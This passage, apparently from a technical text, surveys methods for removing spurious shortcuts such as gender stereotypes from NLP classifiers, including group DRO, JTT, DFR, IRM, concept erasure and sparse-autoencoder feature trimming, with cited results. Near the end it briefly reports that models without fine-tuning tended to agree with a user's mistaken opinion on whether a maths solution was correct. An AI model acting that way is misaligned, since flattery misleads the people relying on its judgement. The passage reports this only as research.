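Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct labels. The 60 sentences about men in kitchens are 0.6% of the invented corpus. If their average loss is 0.9 and the average for all other sentences is 0.1, the overall average is about 0.105. Lowering the loss on those 60 sentences to 0.1 would reduce the overall average by only about 0.005.

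Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), summing over the examples i in group g

Here θ is the model's parameters, n_g is the number of examples in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one example. For "kitchen" there are four groups: women and men, each with and without the word. The loss to reduce is now 0.9, the loss for men in kitchens, and training concentrates on that group until another group has a higher loss.

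Unlike training on a balanced subset, group DRO keeps all the data, but it requires knowing the group of every training example. If the shortcut is a word like "kitchen", a line of code can check for it, but if the shortcut is something like the religion a comment refers to, people may have to read every text.

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO can fail in large networks, which can fit every training example almost perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero for every group, leaving almost nothing to minimise, although the rare groups still do badly on new data. On MultiNLI, BERT's worst-group accuracy after full training was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with group DRO. With early stopping, the figures were 66.0% and 77.7%, and group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy never rose above 41.1% with ordinary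 training, but reached 88.3% with group DRO and early stopping.

### Training again on the early mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method, JTT, that needs no group labels for the training examples. JTT trains a classifier briefly and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a new classifier on data in which each of those examples appears λ times, where λ is a number the developers choose. A briefly trained classifier tends to learn easy shortcuts, so its mistakes should include many conflict cases.

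Conflict cases were a small part of the examples JTT repeated. On MultiNLI, the repeated mistakes included 67.1% of the worst group, but that group made up only 2.2% of the mistakes, compared with 1.0% of the training data. JTT still closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO across two image tasks and two text tasks.

Developers still need to know the shortcut to choose λ and the length of the first training run. Liu and colleagues chose both by measuring worst-group accuracy on a smaller validation set with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. A validation set of 993 photographs was enough for that task.

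JTT may work poorly for a gender classifier. If nearly every training sentence has a clear pronoun, even a briefly trained classifier makes few mistakes, and some of those will be on mislabeled sentences, which JTT then repeats in the second round of training. Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out of their experiments on toxic comments because BERT got only about 3% of the examples wrong, too few for the second round to work. But Liu and colleagues had gained 12 points with JTT on the same dataset, so the outcome seems to depend on the details of the first training run.

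### Refitting only the last layer

A neural classifier ends with a layer much like logistic regression, which weighs the features the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the earlier layers often learn the legitimate features well even when the output depends on a shortcut. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.7% on the pictures with grey backgrounds. Even a network trained only on matching backgrounds scored 94% on them, although it scored 38.4% on the ordinary test pictures.

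Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), therefore leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Developers train the classifier as usual, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small set of examples with groups of equal size. This works better with examples the network has not trained on.

For "kitchen", the smallest group has 60 sentences, so a set with equal numbers from all four groups would have only 240, and BERT represents each sentence with 768 numbers. To avoid overfitting, Kirichenko and colleagues used a penalty that sets many weights to zero and averaged the results over ten random balanced subsets. The refitting takes minutes, even for a large collection.

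The table shows the results they compiled for BERT on MultiNLI and on CivilComments, where mentions of certain identities are a shortcut for toxicity.

| Method | Group labels needed | MultiNLI: worst group | MultiNLI: average | CivilComments: worst group | CivilComments: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| JTT | Validation set, for tuning | 72.6% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
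| DFR | Validation set, for tuning and refitting | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| Group DRO | All examples | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

The methods that use more group labels do better on MultiNLI, but all three are within a point of each other on CivilComments. Liu and colleagues note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well on CivilComments as group DRO, so some of the improvement may come from correcting for the rarity of toxic comments rather than from removing the identity shortcut.

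### Training beside a model of the shortcut

A product of experts needs no group labels, but it does need a model of the shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a simple model that can see only the shortcut. They then train the main classifier in combination with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With two labels, this amounts to adding their log-odds:

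log-odds(combined) = log-odds(main) + log-odds(shortcut)

Training updates only the main classifier, but the loss is computed on the combined output of both models. Suppose the shortcut model gives "woman" a probability of 70% for a text containing "kitchen", which is a log-odds of 0.85. If that matches how well the word predicts gender in the training data, the main classifier can't reduce the loss by adding its own weight for "kitchen", but it can by learning from "she" and "he". After training, the developers discard the shortcut model and use only the main classifier.

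Developers who have built a partial-input baseline for gender can use it as the shortcut model, and it can counter shortcuts based on topic or style that no word list would capture. But if the baseline's input still contains target words such as "husband", the main classifier will learn to ignore those words too.

The method assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known. To test what happens when they are not, Clark and colleagues added two markers to inference examples. The marker at the start usually indicated the correct label, and the one at the end showed whether the first was reliable. When the first marker was random, the label it indicated should have received an average probability of 33%. The main classifier gave it 22.5%, because it had learned to cancel out the shortcut model's mistakes.

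Something similar could happen if "kitchen" predicts women in sentences about homes but not in sentences about restaurants. The main classifier might then lean toward "man" whenever a restaurant appears. To correct this, the researchers let the main classifier learn how much weight to give the shortcut model on each example, which brought the figure to 34.5%. That version can learn to ignore the shortcut model, so they added a penalty to prevent this. They tuned the penalty on the test data, which makes its results look better than they would be in practice.

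### Comparing sources in which the correlation differs

Developers who don't know what the shortcut is can look for correlations that change from one source of data to another. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the example of photographs from two countries. Cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other, while the shape of a cow is the same in both. The classifier should discard the link between cows and grass because it varies, but pooling and shuffling the pictures hides that variation.

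Minimising the error on the worse of the two sources doesn't solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training on some weighted mixture of the sources. In any mixture of these two, 80 to 90% of the cows are on grass. Group DRO works because it defines groups by the shortcut, so some weighting of the groups removes the correlation.

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) instead looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every source. The practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

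Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here e stands for a source, Φ for the classifier's output in log-odds, and Rᵉ for its average loss on that source. The number w multiplies the output and is fixed at 1. If scaling all outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss on a source, the gradient for that source is not zero, which adds a penalty. The penalty's weight is λ.

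Suppose that 70% of the kitchen sentences in newspapers are about women, and 90% of those in novels. With equal numbers from each source, a classifier that sees only "kitchen" would learn to predict the pooled share of 80%, a log-odds of 1.39. For the usual loss, the gradient is the log-odds times the difference between the predicted and the actual share. It is 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.14 for newspapers, where the classifier is too confident, and −0.14 for novels, where it is not confident enough. Both gradients are zero only if the log-odds is 0, which means the classifier ignores "kitchen". "She" is equally reliable in both sources, so the classifier can use it and still have both gradients at zero.

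If "kitchen" had the same 80% link in both sources, the gradients would be zero and IRM would keep the shortcut. IRM therefore can't remove a stereotype that is equally strong in every source. The share of women should also be similar in all the sources. Otherwise the best prediction can differ between them for legitimate reasons, and the penalty discourages the model from making it.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM in their experiment on ten pairs of occupations, in which ordinary training averaged below chance. For each pair, they built two training sets, in which gender matched the occupation's stereotype 99% and 80% of the time, and a test set in which it never did. They trained a single-layer classifier on top of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and kept DistilBERT's own parameters fixed. The table shows averages over three runs, with a quarter of the training labels corrupted.

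| Occupations | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney, paralegal | 8.4% | 47.1% |
| Professor, psychologist | 22.5% | 79.6% |
| Chiropractor, psychologist | 33.9% | 77.4% |
| Chiropractor, nurse | 41.9% | 73.6% |
| Physician, nurse | 35.0% | 83.6% |
| DJ, nurse | 47.1% | 91.7% |
| Rapper, psychologist | 39.8% | 79.4% |
| DJ, paralegal | 74.9% | 81.5% |
| Rapper, paralegal | 77.3% | 86.9% |
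| Rapper, nurse | 52.7% | 87.0% |
| Mean | 43.4% | 78.8% |

IRM helped with every pair, though the result for DJs and paralegals varied widely between runs. The result for attorneys and paralegals remained below the 50% expected by chance, so gender was probably still influencing the output. The language models that Matton and colleagues trained on balanced data did far better on these two occupations, but they had uncorrupted labels and more than one trainable layer, so the comparison doesn't show whether IRM or the restricted classifier caused the weaker result.

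The experiment shows that IRM can work when the sources differ in the right way, but the researchers created that difference by resampling biographies according to gender. Anyone with those gender labels could have balanced the data directly, and the researchers did not compare IRM with balancing, group DRO or DFR. IRM has had weaker results with naturally occurring sources. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a large benchmark in which IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training, and a study of language inference in which it helped little when the sources were different genres of text. It did better in that study when the researchers constructed sources that differed in a known shortcut.

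### Comparing the methods on the same shortcuts

UNMASK's patterns also allow a direct comparison of several removal methods. Ravuru and Srivastava ran each pattern's code on the training data to sort the examples into groups without human labelling. They gave these groups to DFR and used the same patterns to build the shortcut model for the product of experts.

On CivilComments, DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% for BERT using human labels for the identities. The product of experts did less well, at 66.0% for BERT and 64.9% for RoBERTa.

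The ranking was reversed for language inference, tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share their words, so that word overlap is useless as a clue. A product of experts that also gave more weight to rare groups raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's scores on HANS varied by more than four points between runs, so the size of its gain is uncertain. DFR didn't improve accuracy on HANS, and it lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples by 3.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to grammatical patterns that are spread across the three labels, which a new last layer can't reweight.

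The quality of the pattern list also affects the results, but a better list doesn't always help. With DFR, groups based on UNMASK's patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 68.2% for groups based on single high-PMI words that had passed the same statistical checks. With the product of experts, UNMASK's patterns gave only 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for a plain list of high-PMI words. For all eight identities, the model trained with UNMASK's patterns was more accurate than the word-list model on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones. It had weakened the link between identities and toxicity so much that it missed more of the abuse aimed at those groups.

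For a gender classifier, swapping the target signal is a sensible first choice when the labels depend on pronouns and nouns that developers can list. It balances every context word at once and needs no special training method. If the classifier still relies on "kitchen" afterwards, DFR is easy to try because it keeps the trained network and needs only a few conflict cases. A product of experts makes more sense when the shortcut consists of many weak words. IRM makes more sense when nobody can identify the shortcut but the texts come from clearly different sources.

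### What invariance costs

A classifier that ignores a correlation loses accuracy wherever the correlation still holds. Grunenwald and colleagues measured this in nine controlled tests, which combined three kinds of text with three ways of creating a shortcut. In some tests they inserted words such as "moon" and "sun" that matched the label 70% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training when new data contained the same shortcut, and 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate when the shortcut was reversed.

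A further experiment inserted the names of real actors into film reviews. In the training data, "Morgan Freeman" usually occurred in positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" in negative ones. After ordinary training, the classifier was right on 87.0% of test reviews where the name matched the review's sentiment and 57.4% of those where it didn't. With a strong IRM penalty, the figures were 72.6% and 67.1%. Accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

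These figures imply that, among reviews with one of the names, the strong penalty would improve overall accuracy only if the name were misleading in more than about 60% of them. If the correlation disappeared, so that names were misleading half the time, ordinary training would still give higher accuracy. The strong penalty also overcorrected, making the classifier better at recognising positive reviews when they contained the name it had learned to associate with negative ones. A penalty one tenth as strong raised accuracy across the three kinds of test review from 73.9% to 74.5%, but left most of the reliance on the names in place.

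A developer might accept a few more errors overall so that they no longer fall mostly on sentences about men in kitchens. Removing the shortcut should reduce accuracy less for a gender classifier than for one that judges film reviews, since context adds little when a sentence contains a clear "he" or "she". Most of the lost accuracy would come from sentences with a rare gendered noun such as "widower" and from sentences with no word that states gender.

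## Removing the shortcut from a trained model

Retraining isn't always possible. A developer may have the finished classifier but not the labelled data, or may have no examples of men in kitchens to train on. The developer can still erase information from the model's activations, switch off some of its components, or leave the model unchanged and correct its predictions. The first two methods require finding the part of the model that processes the shortcut.

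### Probes and causal mediation

A neural classifier passes each sentence through a series of layers, each of which produces activations. To probe one layer for "kitchen", researchers run a few thousand sentences through the model and save that layer's activations. They then train a probe, usually a logistic regression, to predict from the activations whether a sentence contains the word. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the layer encodes the word. Probing every layer shows where the word is easiest to detect.

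But a model can encode a property without using it. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, the first determined by the pronoun and the second by whether the sentence mentions a kitchen. If the next step computes the log-odds of "woman" as four times the first number plus zero times the second, a probe for "kitchen" will be perfectly accurate even though the word has no effect on the output. The probe may also have learned to work out the property itself, in which case its accuracy reflects its own training more than the model's.

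Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in BERT (*LEACE*, 2023). Earlier research had found that probes read a word's part of speech best from BERT's early layers. But when Belrose and colleagues erased that information from one layer at a time, BERT's word predictions changed only slightly until layer 8 and worsened most at layer 11. A developer who used the probe to choose a layer would therefore have intervened in the wrong place. The later layers may be able to rebuild the information from the surrounding words when it is missing early on.

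Causal mediation analysis directly measures what a model uses. The method comes from the study of treatments, where a drug may affect patients both directly and indirectly, for example by causing headaches for which they take aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied it to language models, with a change to the input as the treatment and a component of the model as the mediator, like the aspirin.

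Their main model was GPT-2, a language model from 2019. After "The nurse said that", it gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Replacing "nurse" with "man" therefore multiplied the ratio by more than 90, which is the total effect. To measure how much of this effect passes through one component, the researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt but set that component to the value it had taken for "man". The resulting change is the indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and held the component at its "nurse" value.

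Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured how the model's preference between the two endings shifted. In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. The first six heads that their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. The effect was not concentrated in a few heads in an untrained copy of the model, so the pattern comes from training.

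The components this method finds depend on which words are swapped. Replacing "nurse" with "man" exchanges a context word for a target word, so the components that respond may also carry legitimate information about gender, and switching them off could damage a gender classifier. Researchers would find only the components behind the shortcut by replacing "kitchen" with "garage" and leaving the pronoun unchanged.

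### Tracing a planted shortcut to attention heads

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) made this cleaner kind of swap using a shortcut they had planted. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some of the positive reviews and another actor's name into some of the negative ones. The planted names appeared in 72 of 24,862 training reviews, about 0.3%.

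That was enough to create a strong shortcut. When test reviews kept their original names, the classifier correctly classified 84% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones. When the researchers inserted the misleading actor's name, those figures fell to 54% and 33%. With planted names in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name.

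To trace the shortcut, the researchers copied positive reviews that contained the "negative" actor's name and replaced it with a random name of the same length and gender. They then transferred activations from the altered reviews into the originals, one component at a time, and measured how much the output changed. One attention head in layer 11 had by far the largest direct effect, followed by two in layer 10. These heads used information that earlier parts of the network, especially the first layer, had attached to the actor's name, and pushed the output toward a label regardless of the rest of the review.

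To measure how much of the shortcut this route explains, the researchers also gave the classifier reviews with random names and copied in only the activations along the route from the versions with the "negative" actor. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the actor's name was in the text. The route therefore accounts for a little over half of the effect on those reviews, and the rest must come through other parts of the network.

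Switching off the heads that moved the output most still reduced the average accuracy loss caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. Most of the remaining effect was in negative reviews that contained the "positive" actor, where accuracy was 11 points lower than with the original names.

Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for the ones that researchers switch off. A planted name is also easy to remove because it is one fixed phrase that always appeared with the same label. An association between kitchens and women that a model learned from millions of sentences may involve more components, although the small number of heads that Vig and colleagues found suggests that it need not involve very many.

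### Erasing a direction from the activations

Developers can erase one kind of information from all the activations in a layer instead of switching off a component. Most of the evidence comes from the reverse case, in which the classifier should predict a person's occupation without using gender.

One can picture BERT's 768 numbers for a biography as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. The biographies of women and men form two overlapping clouds of points. A linear classifier, such as logistic regression, separates them with a flat boundary, and its weights w form an arrow at right angles to that boundary. Moving every point along the arrow until it lies on the boundary removes everything this classifier was using:

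h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

Here h is the original activation and h′ the new one, and the boundary passes through the origin. With w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), w·h is 10 and w·w is 25, so the formula subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) from h and gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The classifier's score for h′ is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, and every other projected point also scores 0.

One projection is rarely enough, because a new classifier can often use another direction to predict gender. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the two steps, training a classifier and projecting, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common group. They call this iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The nullspace is the set of points that a classifier scores as zero.

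The first test of INLP used embeddings of words with male or female associations. Before INLP, a linear classifier could separate the two sets of words perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", only lowered it to 80.7%. Evidently the embeddings encode gender in many ways that people wouldn't think to list.

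Ravfogel and colleagues measured the gender gap on Bias in Bios as the root mean square of the differences between women's and men's recognition rates in the 28 occupations, which gives more weight to large differences. For a classifier built on BERT, INLP reduced the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. For a classifier that used only which words occur, the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%.

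The BERT result took 300 rounds. Each round removes one dimension, along with anything else the model stored there. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues showed in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that most of this removal is unnecessary. They removed only the direction from the average point for one gender to the average point for the other. On the word embeddings, this prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

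### Why equal averages are enough

Belrose and colleagues proved why removing a single direction can be enough. If two groups have the same average activation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations and always outputs the same probability. This guarantee holds only if the averages are equal.

The first half of the proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. If both groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average score. The usual losses are convex, so replacing all the scores in a group with their average never increases the group's mean loss. A classifier that gives every input this shared average score therefore does at least as well as the original.

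Many different edits make the averages equal. LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance. For two groups, the formula is:

h′ = h − [ δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ] δ

In this formula, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together. The fraction in square brackets acts as a linear estimate of the person's gender from the whole activation. LEACE then moves the activation parallel to the line between the two averages, by the amount of that estimate.

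LEACE has an advantage over an ordinary projection when a number in the activation mixes gender with something else. Suppose the second number measures how much medical vocabulary a biography contains, and the first equals the second plus 1 for women and minus 1 for men. A projection at right angles to δ sets the first number to the same value for everybody. LEACE subtracts 1 for women and adds 1 for men, which keeps the medical content of the first number.

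On Bias in Bios, LEACE reduced the gender gap of a BERT-based classifier from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the occupation classifier on the erased activations raised the gap to 0.158 and accuracy to 78.1%. The refitted classifier still treated women and men differently because it used other differences between their activations, even though the average activations were equal.

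### What the guarantee leaves out

The gap may return because LEACE equalises women's and men's average activations over all occupations together. Among nurses, women's activations might be higher than men's along some direction, and among surgeons lower by the same amount. The two differences cancel overall, but a classifier deciding whether someone is a nurse can still use the difference among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this global protection from the stricter requirement that the averages match within each task label. Ravfogel and colleagues had already adjusted INLP for this reason, training the gender classifier in each round on biographies from a single occupation chosen at random.

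The guarantee also applies only to linear classifiers. Suppose one number in the activation is always 0 for men, while for women it is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so the condition holds, but a network that squares the number can identify every woman. After 35 rounds of INLP on the word embeddings, linear classifiers did no better than chance, but a small neural network could still recover the words' gender with 85.0% accuracy.

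Preventing a linear score from achieving a lower loss doesn't prevent it from ranking men and women differently. In the same example, the unaltered number ranks a random man above a random woman 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes this point about AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. Developers who use a classifier to sort candidates should therefore check the ranking separately.

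The effect of erasure also depends on where in the network it happens. A guarantee about linear classifiers is useful just before a classifier's last layer, because that layer is linear. If the information is erased earlier, later layers can recover any nonlinear traces that remain. Belrose and colleagues suggest erasing the information at every layer, fitting each erasure to activations that the previous ones have already changed. In *Shielded Representations* (2023), Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov instead train a neural network as the probe and use its gradients to move each activation to a point where the probe can't predict its group. This targets nonlinear traces, but a different network might still detect some. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the activation, unless researchers know in detail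 how the data arose.

When gender is the label, erasing it would destroy the target signal, so developers would have to erase the presence of "kitchen" instead. In the invented corpus, 70% of the sentences with "kitchen" are about women, compared with just under 50% of the others. The difference between the two groups' average activations therefore includes about a fifth of the difference between sentences about women and sentences about men. Removing it would weaken the effect of pronouns along with the shortcut. Calculating the averages from minimal pairs, or from a set with equal numbers of women and men in kitchens, avoids this. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a variant that gives the same linear protection while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label.

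### What erasure costs

Erasing information that overlaps with the label can severely reduce a model's accuracy on its task. In their tests of UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase the patterns they had found to influence each model. On natural language inference, BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples fell by about 15 percentage points. On a second dataset, BERT's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 62.6%, while RoBERTa's fell only from 84.3% to 82.3%.

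The patterns themselves probably explain much of the loss. A hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise is more likely to follow from it, so erasing word overlap also removes some evidence for the correct answer. BERT relied on more of these patterns than RoBERTa did, so erasing them could hurt it more. Ravuru and Srivastava describe their erasure as an orthogonal projection, which can remove more than the original LEACE formula would, and this may have added to the loss.

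Erasure also helped on toxic comments, where a mention of a religion or ethnic group has less to do with the label. It raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4% for BERT and from 55.7% to 64.6% for RoBERTa. Refitting the last layer on balanced groups did better there, so erasure is hard to recommend when balanced examples are available.

Collateral damage can also mislead researchers who use erasure to measure how much a model relies on a kind of information. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing an equal number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model clearly relied on part-of-speech information. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so researchers using only that method would have greatly overestimated the reliance.

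### Switching off features that a person can interpret

Most of these methods require developers to name the shortcut before they can remove it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), which instead lets a person see what the classifier is using and decide what to remove.

The individual numbers in an activation are a poor basis for such decisions because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation x as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

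x = b + Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + error

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current text, and b is a constant. The dictionary contains 64 times as many features as x has numbers, but training penalises active features, so only a few have a strength above zero for any one text. This makes a feature more likely to correspond to something a person can name, such as female-associated language in biographies of women.

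SHIFT starts by estimating how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy, using an approximation to the indirect effect from causal mediation. A person then examines each influential feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words whose probabilities change when it is switched off. They set to zero the features they judge irrelevant to the task. They can then train the edited classifier further on the original data to recover any lost accuracy.

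Marks and colleagues tested this on an extreme version of Bias in Bios. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. There were no conflict cases, and balancing, group DRO and refitting the last layer all need at least a few. The researchers built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. They found 67 influential features and judged 55 irrelevant to the occupation.

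They measured the results on biographies of equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, agreement with gender is the share of people for whom the classifier predicts the occupation paired with their gender in training. A classifier that ignores gender would score 50%.

| Method | Correct occupation | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
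|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Switching off 55 neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Switching off 55 features, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Switching off the gender features removed most of the classifier's reliance on gender before any retraining. Choosing the features by human judgement worked as well overall as choosing them with the help of balanced labels, and better for the worst-performing group. The comparison with neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, shows how much the dictionary contributes, because the researchers tried to judge neurons by eye but gave up when they could interpret almost none of them. Further training used the same data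 that had created the shortcut, but with the gender features switched off, the classifier had to fit that data in other ways.

The experiment probably makes the method look easier than it would be in practice. Professors and nurses have very different biographies, so the classifier still had plenty of legitimate evidence to use after the shortcut was removed. The researchers also knew that gender was the shortcut, which the procedure doesn't require, and knowing this may have helped them judge the features. The autoencoders failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and a shortcut in that remainder would stay hidden. SHIFT also requires autoencoders for the model, which are expensive to train.

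Rare concepts are especially difficult because a general autoencoder may have no feature for them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses specialised autoencoders to capture such concepts. It applies the circuit-finding procedure from *Sparse Feature Circuits* to a Bias in Bios classifier, using both a general and a fine-tuned autoencoder. For a gender classifier, the features would also have to separate stereotyped context words from words that indicate gender. A person could safely switch off a feature that responds to cooking, but switching off one that responds to both "she" and "kitchen" would remove part of the target signal.

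### Correcting predictions with edited inputs

Some users can't change a model at all and can only send it text and read its predictions. Matton and colleagues developed counterfactual test-time augmentation (CTTA) for this situation. For each input, an editor, usually another language model, writes one version for every possible value of the shortcut. The classifier makes a prediction for each version, and the method takes a weighted average:

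f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) · M(xₛ)

Here xₛ is the version of the text with shortcut value s, M is the classifier's predicted probability, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. When gender is the shortcut, there are two versions, one about a woman and one about a man. The person's actual gender no longer affects the result, as long as it doesn't affect the weights or the rest of the edited text.

Suppose the training data contains equal numbers of attorneys and paralegals, and 95% of the paralegals are women while 95% of the attorneys are men. One biography describes duties and training that, gender aside, imply a 0.70 probability that the person is a paralegal, or odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. A classifier that has learned the training pattern multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19 if the person is a woman and divides them by 19 if the person is a man. The predicted probability of paralegal is therefore 0.98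 for the woman and 0.11 for the man.

Equal weights give an average of 0.54, which no longer depends on gender but is too low. The correct average weights each version by that gender's share of the training biographies with the same content. Of those biographies, 70% describe paralegals, 95% of whom are women, and 30% describe attorneys, 5% of whom are women. The weight for the woman's version is therefore 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68, and the weight for the man's is 0.32. The weighted average is 0.68 × 0.98 + 0.32 × 0.11 = 0.70.

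Equal weights still rank the biographies correctly, because both predictions rise with the true probability, and so does their average. In this example, true probabilities of 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90 become 0.46, 0.54 and 0.66. The averages are good enough for ranking candidates but poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the predictions turn out to be right.

Calculating the optimal weights required the 0.70 that the method is supposed to find. Matton and colleagues instead estimate the weights from the probability the language model assigns to each version of the text. If the model has learned the training data well, it should assign the woman's version of this biography about twice the probability of the man's, which gives weights of 0.68 and 0.32. This works only if the model's text probabilities reflect the same data as its classifications, and if the edit hasn't made one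 version less probable just by making it clumsier.

The researchers tested both kinds of weights in their attorney and paralegal experiment, with the link between gender and occupation reversed. They had trained some models to predict the whole text and the label, and others to predict only the label. The calibration error in the table is the average distance between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

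| Method | Text and label: AUROC | Text and label: calibration error | Label only: AUROC | Label only: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.271 | 0.572 | 0.378 | 0.506 |
| CTTA, equal weights | 0.913 | 0.176 | 0.945 | 0.151 |
| CTTA, model's weights | 0.930 | 0.051 | 0.814 | 0.229 |
| Balanced training | 0.938 | 0.067 | 0.945 | 0.078 |

CTTA raised AUROC from 0.271 to 0.930 without changing the models, almost matching the 0.938 from training on balanced data. Models trained on the whole text had learned how gender and content go together, so their text probabilities gave useful weights. Equal weights were much better for models trained only on the label, which hadn't learned this.

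Users who don't know how a model was trained can run three checks on unlabelled texts. They use equal weights if changing the shortcut moves the prediction too little for the choice of weights to matter, if one version nearly always gets most of the weight, or if the weights don't rise and fall with the predicted label. This procedure picked the better method for both kinds of training in the table.

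For models without fine-tuning, CTTA raised AUROC only from 0.762 to 0.792. Without CTTA, these models scored 0.789 when gender and occupation were unrelated and 0.814 when gender matched the training pattern, so they relied on gender only a little, leaving little for CTTA to correct. They were also worse at telling attorneys from paralegals, which averaging can't fix. Gains were much larger in a second task, where the models judged whether a mathematical solution was correct and the text ended with the user's opinion. Models without fine-tuning tended to agree with the user, so their AUROC was 0.113 when that opinion was usually wrong. CTTA with equal weights raised it to 0.609.

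Like other ways of ignoring a correlation, CTTA reduces performance when the correlation holds. It lowered the AUROC of the models trained on text and label from 0.988 to 0.921 on biographies in which gender matched occupation as it had in training.

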